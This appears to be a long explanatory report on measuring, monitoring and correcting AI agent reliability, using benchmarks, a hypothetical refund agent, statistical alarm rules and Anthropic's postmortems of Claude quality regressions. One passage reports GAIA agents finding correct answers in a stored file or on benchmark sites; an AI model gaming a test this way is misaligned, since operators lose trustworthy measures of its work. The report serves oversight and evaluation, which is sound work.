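**Robustness.** When tools failed, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, though the test was fairly mild. It introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. Rewording the instructions showed larger differences between agents, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most leading models coped well with rewording on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can send an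 agent to entirely different websites.

**Predictability.** Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has improved less. On GAIA, it showed no clear improvement and got worse in some of the newest models. The team reports a general improvement on τ-bench, but most agents' confidence there was still no better than chance at identifying failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

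**Safety.** Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake a refund agent makes.

The newest models on the tracker in late November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker had no results for models released after May 2026.

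### What an average can hide

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can conceal rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.85 on each of the other three dimensions and behaves safely 99% of the time, but causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% of tasks. Its safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

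= 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99

If safety counted as a fourth dimension, the agent's overall score would rise from 0.85 to 0.885, even though the agent would cause 100 catastrophes a day at the retailer's volume.

The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so high-severity violations in 1% of tasks give the same score as low-severity violations in 4%. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the severity of AI agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For such a system, the number of severe failures is more informative than their contribution to an average.

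The team does average the other three dimensions:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Predictability here is measured by the Brier score alone. The tracker's third-ranked agent has an overall score of 0.85, only 0.02 behind the leader, but its discrimination is 0.54, compared with the leader's 0.75, and is tied for the lowest of the 15 agents. The leader would be far more useful to an operator who planned to send uncertain cases to staff, but the overall scores barely reflect this difference.

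The overall score also depends on accuracy, although the team intended its metrics to be independent of it. An agent that claims complete certainty about every task has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so a third of its overall score rises whenever it gets more tasks right. This strengthens the finding that reliability has lagged, because the overall score has improved slowly even though rising accuracy lifts part of it.

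It is harder to judge how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the two scales aren't comparable. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. A measure that gives 0.69 to an agent that fails five tasks in six has little room to rise. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms, and that a straight-line projection of the preprint's results would reach full reliability in three years. They doubt the projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

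A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, criticizes the equal weights. A bank would care much more about harm than about varying costs, while a research assistant's users might have the opposite priorities. The review also raises the possibility that some metrics overlap, which would make the average count the same strength twice. Rabanser and colleagues themselves advise operators to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application. The overall score is reasonable for showing a trend across many models but a poor basis for approving a particular agent.

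### How the required success rate changes the result

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take on each task, then reports the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. For GPT-5, the first figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The task length at 80% was therefore less than a fifth of the length at 50%.

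Newer models can do more, and METR now uses a larger set of tasks, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The GPT-5 figures still show how much a claim about what a model "can do" depends on the required success rate. A refund agent that is right 96% of the time exceeds both of METR's success rates but still makes 400 mistakes a day.

Neither time horizon measures consistency. A model that succeeds on 80% of 25-minute tasks might fail the same 20% every time, or it might fail each task on 20% of attempts.

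The horizons are also less precise than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in the online discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that range, so a small change in its success rate could change the horizon a lot.

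METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that choices in the analysis matter more when models complete most of the available tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered the 50% time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also mentions the growing difficulty of measurement in its full title.

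### Limits of the benchmark evidence

The benchmarks are small. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 percentage points either way. Running each task five times shows how an agent's results vary on those tasks, but it doesn't test the agent on other kinds of request. The Princeton team also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each benchmark. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

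The tests had faults. Removing the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks improved almost every agent's predictability, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. On GAIA, the team found that agents could find the correct answers in a file stored beside the task or on websites that host the benchmark. The team has since removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites.

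A model judge graded the violations, so the results include any errors it made. The PREreview reviewer objects that nobody had fully established the judge's reliability. The severity labels also differ between the judge's instructions and the final scoring. The instructions give exposed personal data a "high" severity of 6 to 8 out of 10, but the scoring counts everything above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5, which a retailer might well consider too lenient.

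The confidence figures come from asking the agent how sure it is, and the answer may depend on how the question is worded. Rabanser and colleagues defend the method because most customers of commercial models can't see the model's internal probabilities, and training a separate predictor requires labelled cases. Operators can also run the same request several times and treat disagreement as a warning. That would expose mistakes that vary between runs, but not the kettle error, which the agent would repeat every time.

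Benchmarks also differ from live use. τ-bench uses simulated customers and a fixed database, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would at the settings that give the best accuracy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's measurements with data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can grade, and that the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. This is one critic's reading of one company's data, but it supports testing an agent on the operator's own cases.

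A more basic objection is that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and an operator might tolerate unpredictable errors if they affected only 1% of tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before this was true. Refunds could require less, since most mistakes cost about $40 and are reversible. Even so, 99% accuracy would leave 100 errors a day, and the retailer would still want to know whether they had a common cause.

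### Replaying recorded cases

The retailer can measure its own agent's repeatability from its decision records. It might choose 500 past requests at random, determine the right answer to each from the delivery notice and other evidence, and run the current agent on each one five times. The 2,500 runs equal a quarter of a day's traffic.

A replay has to recreate the conditions of the original decision:

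1. Set the agent's clock to the date of the request. If the kettle request of 3 March ran with a date in May, it would fail the 30-day rule however the agent counted.
2. Supply the original message, photograph and tool responses from the decision record.
3. Connect the agent to a dummy payment system, so that it can't send real refunds.
4. Hide the later complaint, the employee's correction and the verified answer. The agents in the GAIA tests showed how easily such information leaks.
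5. Use the live temperature and start every run in a new session, with the five runs spread over different times of day.
6. Save the decision, the amount, the steps, the cost and the stated confidence for each run.

Replays are harder when the agent does something new. A repaired agent may ask the carrier for a delivery date that the old one never requested, and the record will contain no reply. Testers can look up the missing fact or simulate the tool. If they drop such cases, they lose those where the agent's behaviour has changed most. The same problem arises in conversations when the agent asks a question that the customer never answered. Testers can start the replay after the customer has supplied all the facts, or use a simulated customer as τ-bench does.

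Suppose the agent gets 470 of the 500 requests right all five times, gets 12 wrong all five times, and gives mixed results on the other 18. Its outcome consistency is 0.97. Of its 100 wrong runs, 60 come from the 12 requests it always gets wrong and 40 from the 18 mixed ones. Engineers should look for a shared cause among the 12, such as late delivery. The mixed requests may involve a vague rule or an unclear photograph, and a majority vote might help with some of them.

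Running each request five times can show patterns across the whole set, but it gives only weak evidence about any single request. An agent that fails a particular request 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting it right five times in a row. A replay also needs verified answers to be useful, because an agent can repeat the same wrong answer every time. The agent that denied the kettle refund would probably deny it in all five runs and score a perfect 1 for consistency.

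After the basic replay, testers can change one condition at a time. They might reword the customers' messages, make the carrier lookup fail, or write dates in another format. Comparing accuracy before and after each change gives the robustness scores for faults the retailer expects.

### A scorecard for the refund agent

The retailer doesn't need all twelve metrics. The order of the agent's steps, for example, matters little if it always gathers the necessary facts. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person checks, and the refund agent's decisions take effect without a check. An invented scorecard might compare the current agent with a proposed replacement:

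| Measure | Limit | Current agent | Proposed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | At most 4% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Requests right in all five runs | At least 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Accuracy on reworded requests, relative to the originals | At least 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Share of errors among the least confident 10% of decisions | At least 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Gap between stated confidence and success rate | At most 2 points | 1 point | 1 point |
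| Refunds sent to the wrong person | None | 0 in 2,500 runs | 2 in 2,500 runs |

The proposed agent is at least as good on the first five measures, and almost any average would favour it. It still fails, because the retailer can't use better results on one measure to excuse breaking the limit on another. Two misdirected refunds in 2,500 runs would mean about eight a day in live use, and a lower error rate elsewhere doesn't help the customers whose money went to a stranger. If managers think a limit is wrong, they can change it for all future versions and record the reason, but they shouldn't waive it for one promising release.

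A zero in the last row doesn't rule out severe failures. If none of 500 independent requests produces one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 a day. Repeating the same 500 requests doesn't narrow this range much. The retailer would need to test thousands of different requests to rule out even a few severe failures a day. It's safer to have the payment system refuse any refund to an account other than the one that paid, whatever the agent decides.

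## Deciding when a change in the figures calls for action

The retailer's scorecard compares two agents before release. After release, the error rate varies from day to day even if the agent never changes. An agent that is wrong 4% of the time will usually make between 360 and 440 errors on 10,000 requests. The retailer needs a rule for telling a real rise from this chance variation, and it should choose that rule before the figures look bad.

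### How many cases a change needs

Suppose the error rate rises from 4% to 5%, which means 100 more wrong decisions a day. A test for this rise can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, and by convention analysts accept a 5% chance of that. It can also miss a real rise. A test with 80% power misses one in five. With these settings, each of the two groups needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

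cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.85 comes from the chosen false-alarm level and power. For the refund agent,

n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) / 0.0001 ≈ 6,700

If every request carried a reliable sign of whether the decision was right, the retailer would collect 6,700 new cases in about 16 hours. Staff reviewing 100 cases a day would need 67 days, even if the retailer already had a reviewed group from before the rise. By then the agent would have made about 6,700 extra errors.

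The model judge described earlier falls between the two. A rise from 4% to 5% moves its flagged rate only from 8% to 8.75%, so the test needs about 21,000 requests per group, or just over two days of traffic. This assumes the judge hasn't changed.

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. But with 300,000 requests in each group, the test can detect even a rise from 4% to 4.14%, which is 14 more errors a day at 10,000 requests a day. The test can't show whether that increase justifies pulling engineers off other work, which is a business decision.

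### Testing both versions on the same requests

The retailer needs fewer cases if it replays the same recorded requests through the old and new versions. The analyst then counts only the requests that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest can't show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each should be right on about half of the counted requests.

Suppose the new version gets 2% of requests wrong that the old one got right, and the opposite happens on 1%. The error rate has risen by one point, as before, but about 2,350 requests are now enough to detect it. The two versions would disagree on around 70 of them, with the new version wrong on 47 and the old one wrong on 23.

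In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this method, a version of McNemar's 1947 test, to check whether cheaper ways of running a language model made it less accurate. When they reran an unchanged model or moved it to different software or hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong, with no significant loss of accuracy. One compressed version switched 8.7% of answers but was about as accurate as the original. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor warning sign, and it is more useful to compare how many became wrong with how many became right.

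On about 20,000 questions, the method detected a drop of only 0.3 points. This result is less reliable than it looks because Kübler and colleagues flagged a model if any of three tests was significant at the 5% level, which could cause false alarms up to 15% of the time.

They also suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. On one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same result in all ten runs of the original model. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the disagreements for two compressed versions. Dropping questions this way suits small numerical changes, but it would be risky for the refund agent, because a new date fault could break requests that the old version got right every time, and the trimmed test set would no longer contain them.

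### Faults that an average hides

Suppose a fault affects only late-delivered parcels, which make up 5% of requests, and lifts the error rate there from 4% to 24%. The agent now makes 120 errors a day on these 500 requests instead of 20. The overall rate rises from 4% to 5%, so anyone watching the total still needs 6,700 cases per group. An analyst who looks only at late parcels needs

n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.1824) / 0.04 ≈ 44

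cases per group. The formula is rough for samples this small, but the difference is enormous. Staff could review 44 late-parcel requests in an afternoon.

Nobody knows in advance which slice of traffic will fail, so the retailer might track 200 of them, by product, carrier, language, payment method and so on. If it tests each at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10

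false alarms every time it looks. With a daily look, that is 300 a month, and engineers will soon stop reading them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each slice at the resulting 0.025% level keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For the late-parcel fault, this raises the number of cases needed from 44 to about 112, still far below 6,700. The correction delays detection more when a fault is small or a slice gets only a few requests a week.

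The retailer could instead treat a first alarm as a reason to review new cases from that slice. Repeating the 5% test on new data would cut ten false alarms to an average of 0.5. The second sample has to be new because the old one contains the coincidence that caused the alarm.

Kübler and colleagues offer another approach for models tested on several tasks. Their "max drop" test picks the task with the most striking decline, then simulates how striking the worst decline would be if nothing had changed. In their simulations, this test worked best when a single task had got worse, while pooling all the answers worked best when the decline was spread across tasks. An operator who doesn't know which kind of decline to expect has reason to watch both the pooled result and the result for each task.

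### Looking every day without more false alarms

An ordinary test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if the analyst tests the data once. If she tests again each morning and stops at the first significant result, each new test adds to the chance of a false alarm. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between identical streams of data, testing after every new pair up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, both set to the 5% level, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons. A sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, raised none.

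Abraham Wald published an early sequential test in 1945. To check whether the refund agent's error rate is still 4% or has risen to 5%, it works like this:

1. Start a score at zero.
2. For each wrong decision, add ln(0.05 / 0.04) = 0.223.
3. For each right decision, add ln(0.95 / 0.96) = −0.0105.
4. Report a rise if the score reaches 2.77, and stop with a verdict of "still 4%" if it falls to −1.56. Otherwise take the next case.

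The limits are ln(0.80 / 0.05) and ln(0.20 / 0.95), which give roughly 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, the test stops after about 1,600 cases on average, compared with about 2,600 for a single planned look. Both figures are well below 6,700 because here the analyst treats the old rate of 4% as known and tests only for a rise.

Netflix, where Lindon and his co-authors worked, uses a different sequential test to compare a new software release with the current one. In one release, some videos took longer to start, and the test detected this in about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's existing tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. Their test compares whole distributions as well as averages, so it can detect a release in which a few viewers wait much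 longer while the average stays the same. For the retailer, a similar fault would be a few huge overpayments offset by many slightly smaller refunds.

The Netflix method lets people check the results at any time, but after 5,000 observations its margin of error is about twice as wide as that of the equivalent single-look method. It therefore needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision. Netflix collects that much in seconds, but the retailer's reviewers take longer.

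### Cumulative-sum charts

Wald's test ends when it reaches a verdict, but a fault can appear the day after. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart uses the same scoring and never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for this case)

A wrong decision adds 0.223 to the score and a right one subtracts 0.0105, so it takes about 21 right decisions to cancel one error. At an error rate of 4%, the agent makes 24 right decisions for each wrong one, and the score keeps falling back to zero. At 5%, it makes only 19, and the score rises. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of right decisions can't hide a later fault.

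The chart raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit, and choosing that limit is the hard part. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, set it by simulation:

1. Simulate many sequences of cases at the normal error rate, each as long as the monitoring period.
2. Run the chart on every sequence without a limit.
3. Note the highest score in each.
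4. For a 5% false-alarm rate, choose the limit that only 5% of these highest scores exceed.

For 30 days of 100 reviewed refunds a day, the limit is roughly 4.2. If the error rate then rises to 5%, the alarm takes about 27 days on average, which is no faster than a single planned test of 2,600 cases. But the chart doesn't require anyone to guess when the rise will begin or how large it will be. If the rate jumps to 8%, the same chart raises the alarm in about five days.

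A chart cannot make up for a shortage of cases. Yearly checks of German hospitals could leave up to a year and a half between an event and a response, so Hubig and her co-authors tested a chart as a replacement. They simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year. In the most favourable setting, with a common problem whose odds tripled, the chart detected more than 99% of declines within the year. For the smallest hospitals, it usually raised no alarm.

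If the chart runs on complaints, the retailer should enter only cases whose waiting window has passed.

### Error budgets

A statistical alarm means that something has probably changed, but managers may still disagree about what to do. In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large online services, teams settle this in advance with an error budget. They set a target success rate, and the budget is the number of failures that the target allows. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target and a million requests in four weeks, which has a budget of 1,000 errors.

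Suppose the retailer sets a target of 95% correct decisions. Over 30 days and 300,000 requests, its budget is 15,000 errors. The burn rate shows how quickly the agent is using it:

burn rate = actual error rate / allowed error rate

At the usual error rate of 4%, the burn rate is 0.8, and 3,000 errors remain in the budget at the end of the period. At 10%, the burn rate is 2, and the budget runs out after 15 days.

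Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends starting values for a service with a target, or service-level objective (SLO), of 99.9%. The last column applies the same values to the retailer.

| Share of the 30-day budget spent | Burn rate | Response | Error rate needed at a 99.9% target | Error rate needed at a 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in 1 hour | 14.4 | Call an engineer now | 1.44% | 72% |
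| 5% in 6 hours | 6 | Call an engineer now | 0.6% | 30% |
| 10% in 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket for a working day | 0.1% | 5% |

Google also checks a shorter window, one twelfth as long, so that the alarm stops soon after the fault does.

These values would be useless for the refund agent, which would have to get 72% of an hour's decisions wrong before the rule alerted an engineer. Google warns that the one-hour rule can never fire at a 90% target, because a total failure uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour. The retailer might instead alert an engineer when the burn rate reaches 2 over six hours. That would mean about 250 errors in 2,500 requests instead of the usual 100, an increase too large to be explained by chance.

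A web server usually detects a failed request immediately, but wrong refunds emerge over weeks. The retailer therefore has to base its budget on the judge's estimates and revise them as outcomes arrive.

The budget affects what teams do because spending it has consequences. Under Thurgood's example policy, a team that exceeds its four-week budget halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review. Thurgood says the policy isn't a punishment and that it halts releases because changes cause about 70% of outages. Google Cloud (2018) calls such a freeze a last resort. In another example from Google Cloud, engineers block releases when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. If the 90-day budget runs out too, they call in senior executives.

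For an AI agent, freezing releases can be the wrong response. If a carrier changes its date format, the fault comes from outside, and the retailer needs a new release to fix it. Errors can also stay within the budget overall while one group gets far more than its share. The late-parcel fault raises the overall error rate to 5%, exactly what a 95% target allows, but almost a quarter of customers with late parcels get the wrong answer.

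### Events that need a response to one case

An error budget counts every failure equally, so a refund sent to a stranger uses only as much of the budget as a $40 overpayment. Such a refund would also barely change the severity score described earlier.

Waiting to detect a change in the rate makes no sense when the event is rare and serious. Suppose the agent exposes one customer's bank details in every 100,000 requests, or about once in ten days, and a new release doubles that rate. To detect the rise with the usual 80% power, the retailer would need about 2.4 million requests per group. Collecting that many would take almost eight months, during which 47 customers would have their details exposed.

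The retailer should therefore act on the first confirmed case. Its rule needs to specify the event, who confirms it, which activity to stop and when that activity can restart. If bank details are exposed, staff might take minutes to block the agent from reading payment data, while still letting it answer questions about delivery. They can look for the cause afterwards.

A single-case rule needs a very accurate trigger. If a model judge wrongly reports an exposure in one request in 1,000, it will stop the agent ten times a day. An exact rule, like the earlier block on refunds to other accounts, is safer if one exists. Where only a judge can detect the event, it can alert a person to check the case before the agent is stopped.

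Google discusses a similar problem in services with little traffic. At ten requests an hour, one failure is a 10% error rate for that hour, which would set off an alarm under a 99.9% target, although many single failures are trivial. Investigating every failure can still make sense if each request is valuable and nobody will retry it. But Google points out that the alert then arrives after the damage, so investigating failures has to supplement safeguards that prevent them.

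### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic investigated and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

| Fault | Start | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Some short Sonnet 4 requests reached servers set up for a new option to handle very long inputs | Fix deployed 4 September; completed on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
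| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code, from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back 2 September |
| Compiler bug exposed by new code | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word; confirmed in Haiku 3.5, suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

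The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

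In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide the compiler bug. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then surfaced, but only under certain conditions. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

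Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because they were too noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer may record a success. Early complaints looked like normal variation, and the company began investigating only in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports together looked like random decline.

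The refund figures show roughly how much the average could have hidden. If misrouting raised the failure rate from 4% to 24%, then at 0.8% of traffic the overall rate would rise by only 0.16 points, and a test would need about 240,000 cases per group to detect the change. At 16% of traffic, it would need about 800. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only 44 cases per group at either stage, but only if each record included which server answered.

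Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read users' conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. Loosening the controls would have exposed many people's private conversations to find a fault in a small share of them. The company chose instead to build better tools for investigating the feedback users submit.

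Anthropic also developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems. A test on a correctly configured server can't reveal that customers' requests are going somewhere else. For the other two faults, Anthropic added pre-release checks for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of choosing likely words, which is slightly less efficient.

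One outside criticism was that the company relied too much on evaluations. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software engineer Mike Hearn remarks that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. Such a test could have caught the discarded words without statistics, but only if it recreated the conditions that triggered the bug. Users remained an important source of warnings, and in 2026 their complaints led Anthropic to discover three more changes that had made Claude Code worse.

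## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

When the retailer finds a fault through an alarm or a complaint, it has to decide what to change. In the kettle case, it needed to pay the customer, repair the date field, and protect other customers with late parcels until the repair was ready.

### Seven corrections

The options differ in how many decisions they affect and how easily the operator can undo them.

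| Correction | What it affects | Time to take effect | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one case | One customer | Hours to days | Hard to recover a payment, but the sum is small |
| Defer similar cases to staff | One kind of request | Minutes | Easy |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Every request | Minutes | Easy, but the retailer loses the new version's improvements meanwhile |
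| Change a prompt or rule | Every request | Hours | Easy to restore the text, hard to foresee side effects |
| Fix data or a tool | Every system that uses it | Days to weeks | Harder, as other systems may come to depend on the change |
| Retrain the model | Potentially all of the agent's behaviour | Weeks | Easy if the old model still exists, but new faults are hard to trace |
| Withdraw the agent | The whole service | Minutes | Easy in software, but staff must handle every request meanwhile |

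A sensible approach is to stop any ongoing harm with the narrowest quick fix that covers the affected cases, then make a lasting correction where the error arises.

Suppose the date fault causes 100 extra errors a day among 500 late-parcel requests, as in the earlier example. At five minutes each, deferring all 500 to staff would take about 42 staff hours a day, which would cost $1,250 at $30 an hour. It would prevent about 100 errors a day that cost $40 each, or $4,000 in total. If the retailer had started deferring late parcels on 18 March, when it paid the kettle customer, it would have avoided about 1,500 errors before the fix of 2 April. Withdrawing the agent would also have prevented these errors, but staff would have needed over 800 hours a day to handle all 10,000 requests. Withdrawal makes sense only if the harm is severe or nobody can tell which requests are at risk.

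A rollback suits a fault that arrived with a release, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. It wouldn't have helped the kettle customer if every earlier version also counted from dispatch. Retraining would also have been a poor choice, because it couldn't supply the delivery date, which the agent never received. A new instruction to "count from delivery" might even have led the agent to invent a date. A lasting correction needed to add the delivery date to the agent's data.

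In the conversations that were half finished on 2 April, the repaired agent should look up the delivery date again before it decides.

### Who can stop the agent

The employee on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, an engineer or the company that supplied the model. A needless one-hour stop delays the roughly 417 requests the retailer receives in that time. But if the agent is exposing bank details, letting it run for an hour while the employee looks for a manager causes damage that nobody can reverse.

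Fewer people should be allowed to restart the agent than to stop it. Before a restart, a named person should confirm that staff have found the cause or put a safeguard in place, because people will be tempted to switch the agent back on too early as the queue grows. The retailer also shouldn't punish anyone for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, or employees will hesitate to stop the agent next time.

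Stopping a faulty agent must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Revoking its access to the payment system works whatever the agent does, whereas a prompt instruction to make no more payments works only if the agent follows it. Staff should rehearse stopping the agent, including what happens to requests that arrive while it is stopped.

### Three changes behind one apparent decline

It can be hard to know which change to undo. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

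| Change | Dates | Purpose | Harm | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Prevent long waits that made the screen seem frozen | Less intelligent answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Make it faster to resume a session | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
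| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Make Opus 4.7 less wordy | Worse code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic chose the lower effort setting deliberately, because in its tests medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. When users complained, the company made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. It restored high effort after users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks. Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, so there was no bug for engineers to find.

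The second change did contain a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so Claude can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic also keeps recent input in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's pause, the cache has expired and the software has to process the whole history again, so engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The repeated clearing also stopped the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

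These changes looked like one vague decline because they affected different people at different times. On 27 March, a developer who returned from a long lunch could have had both the lower effort and the bug, while a colleague who worked without a break had only the lower effort. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was active. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation.

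The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was faulty and doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code.

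The writing instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

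One bad result among many evaluations could be chance, and Anthropic gives neither the sample size nor a margin of error. But the same drop in two models makes chance less likely, and restoring an old prompt is so easy that moderate evidence is enough. Ablation can also miss faults. If either of two lines is enough to cause a problem, the problem remains when only one is removed. Testing every pair of lines in a 40-line prompt would take 780 trials, compared with 40 to test each line alone.

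Anthropic promised several changes to its process:

- More staff will use exactly the version of Claude Code that the public uses.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will continue to test individual lines.
- A change meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial and a gradual release.
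- The code review tool will see more of the related code.

It also reset all subscribers' usage limits. The postmortem gives no figures on whether users got better results after 20 April, which would have been the best evidence that the corrections worked.

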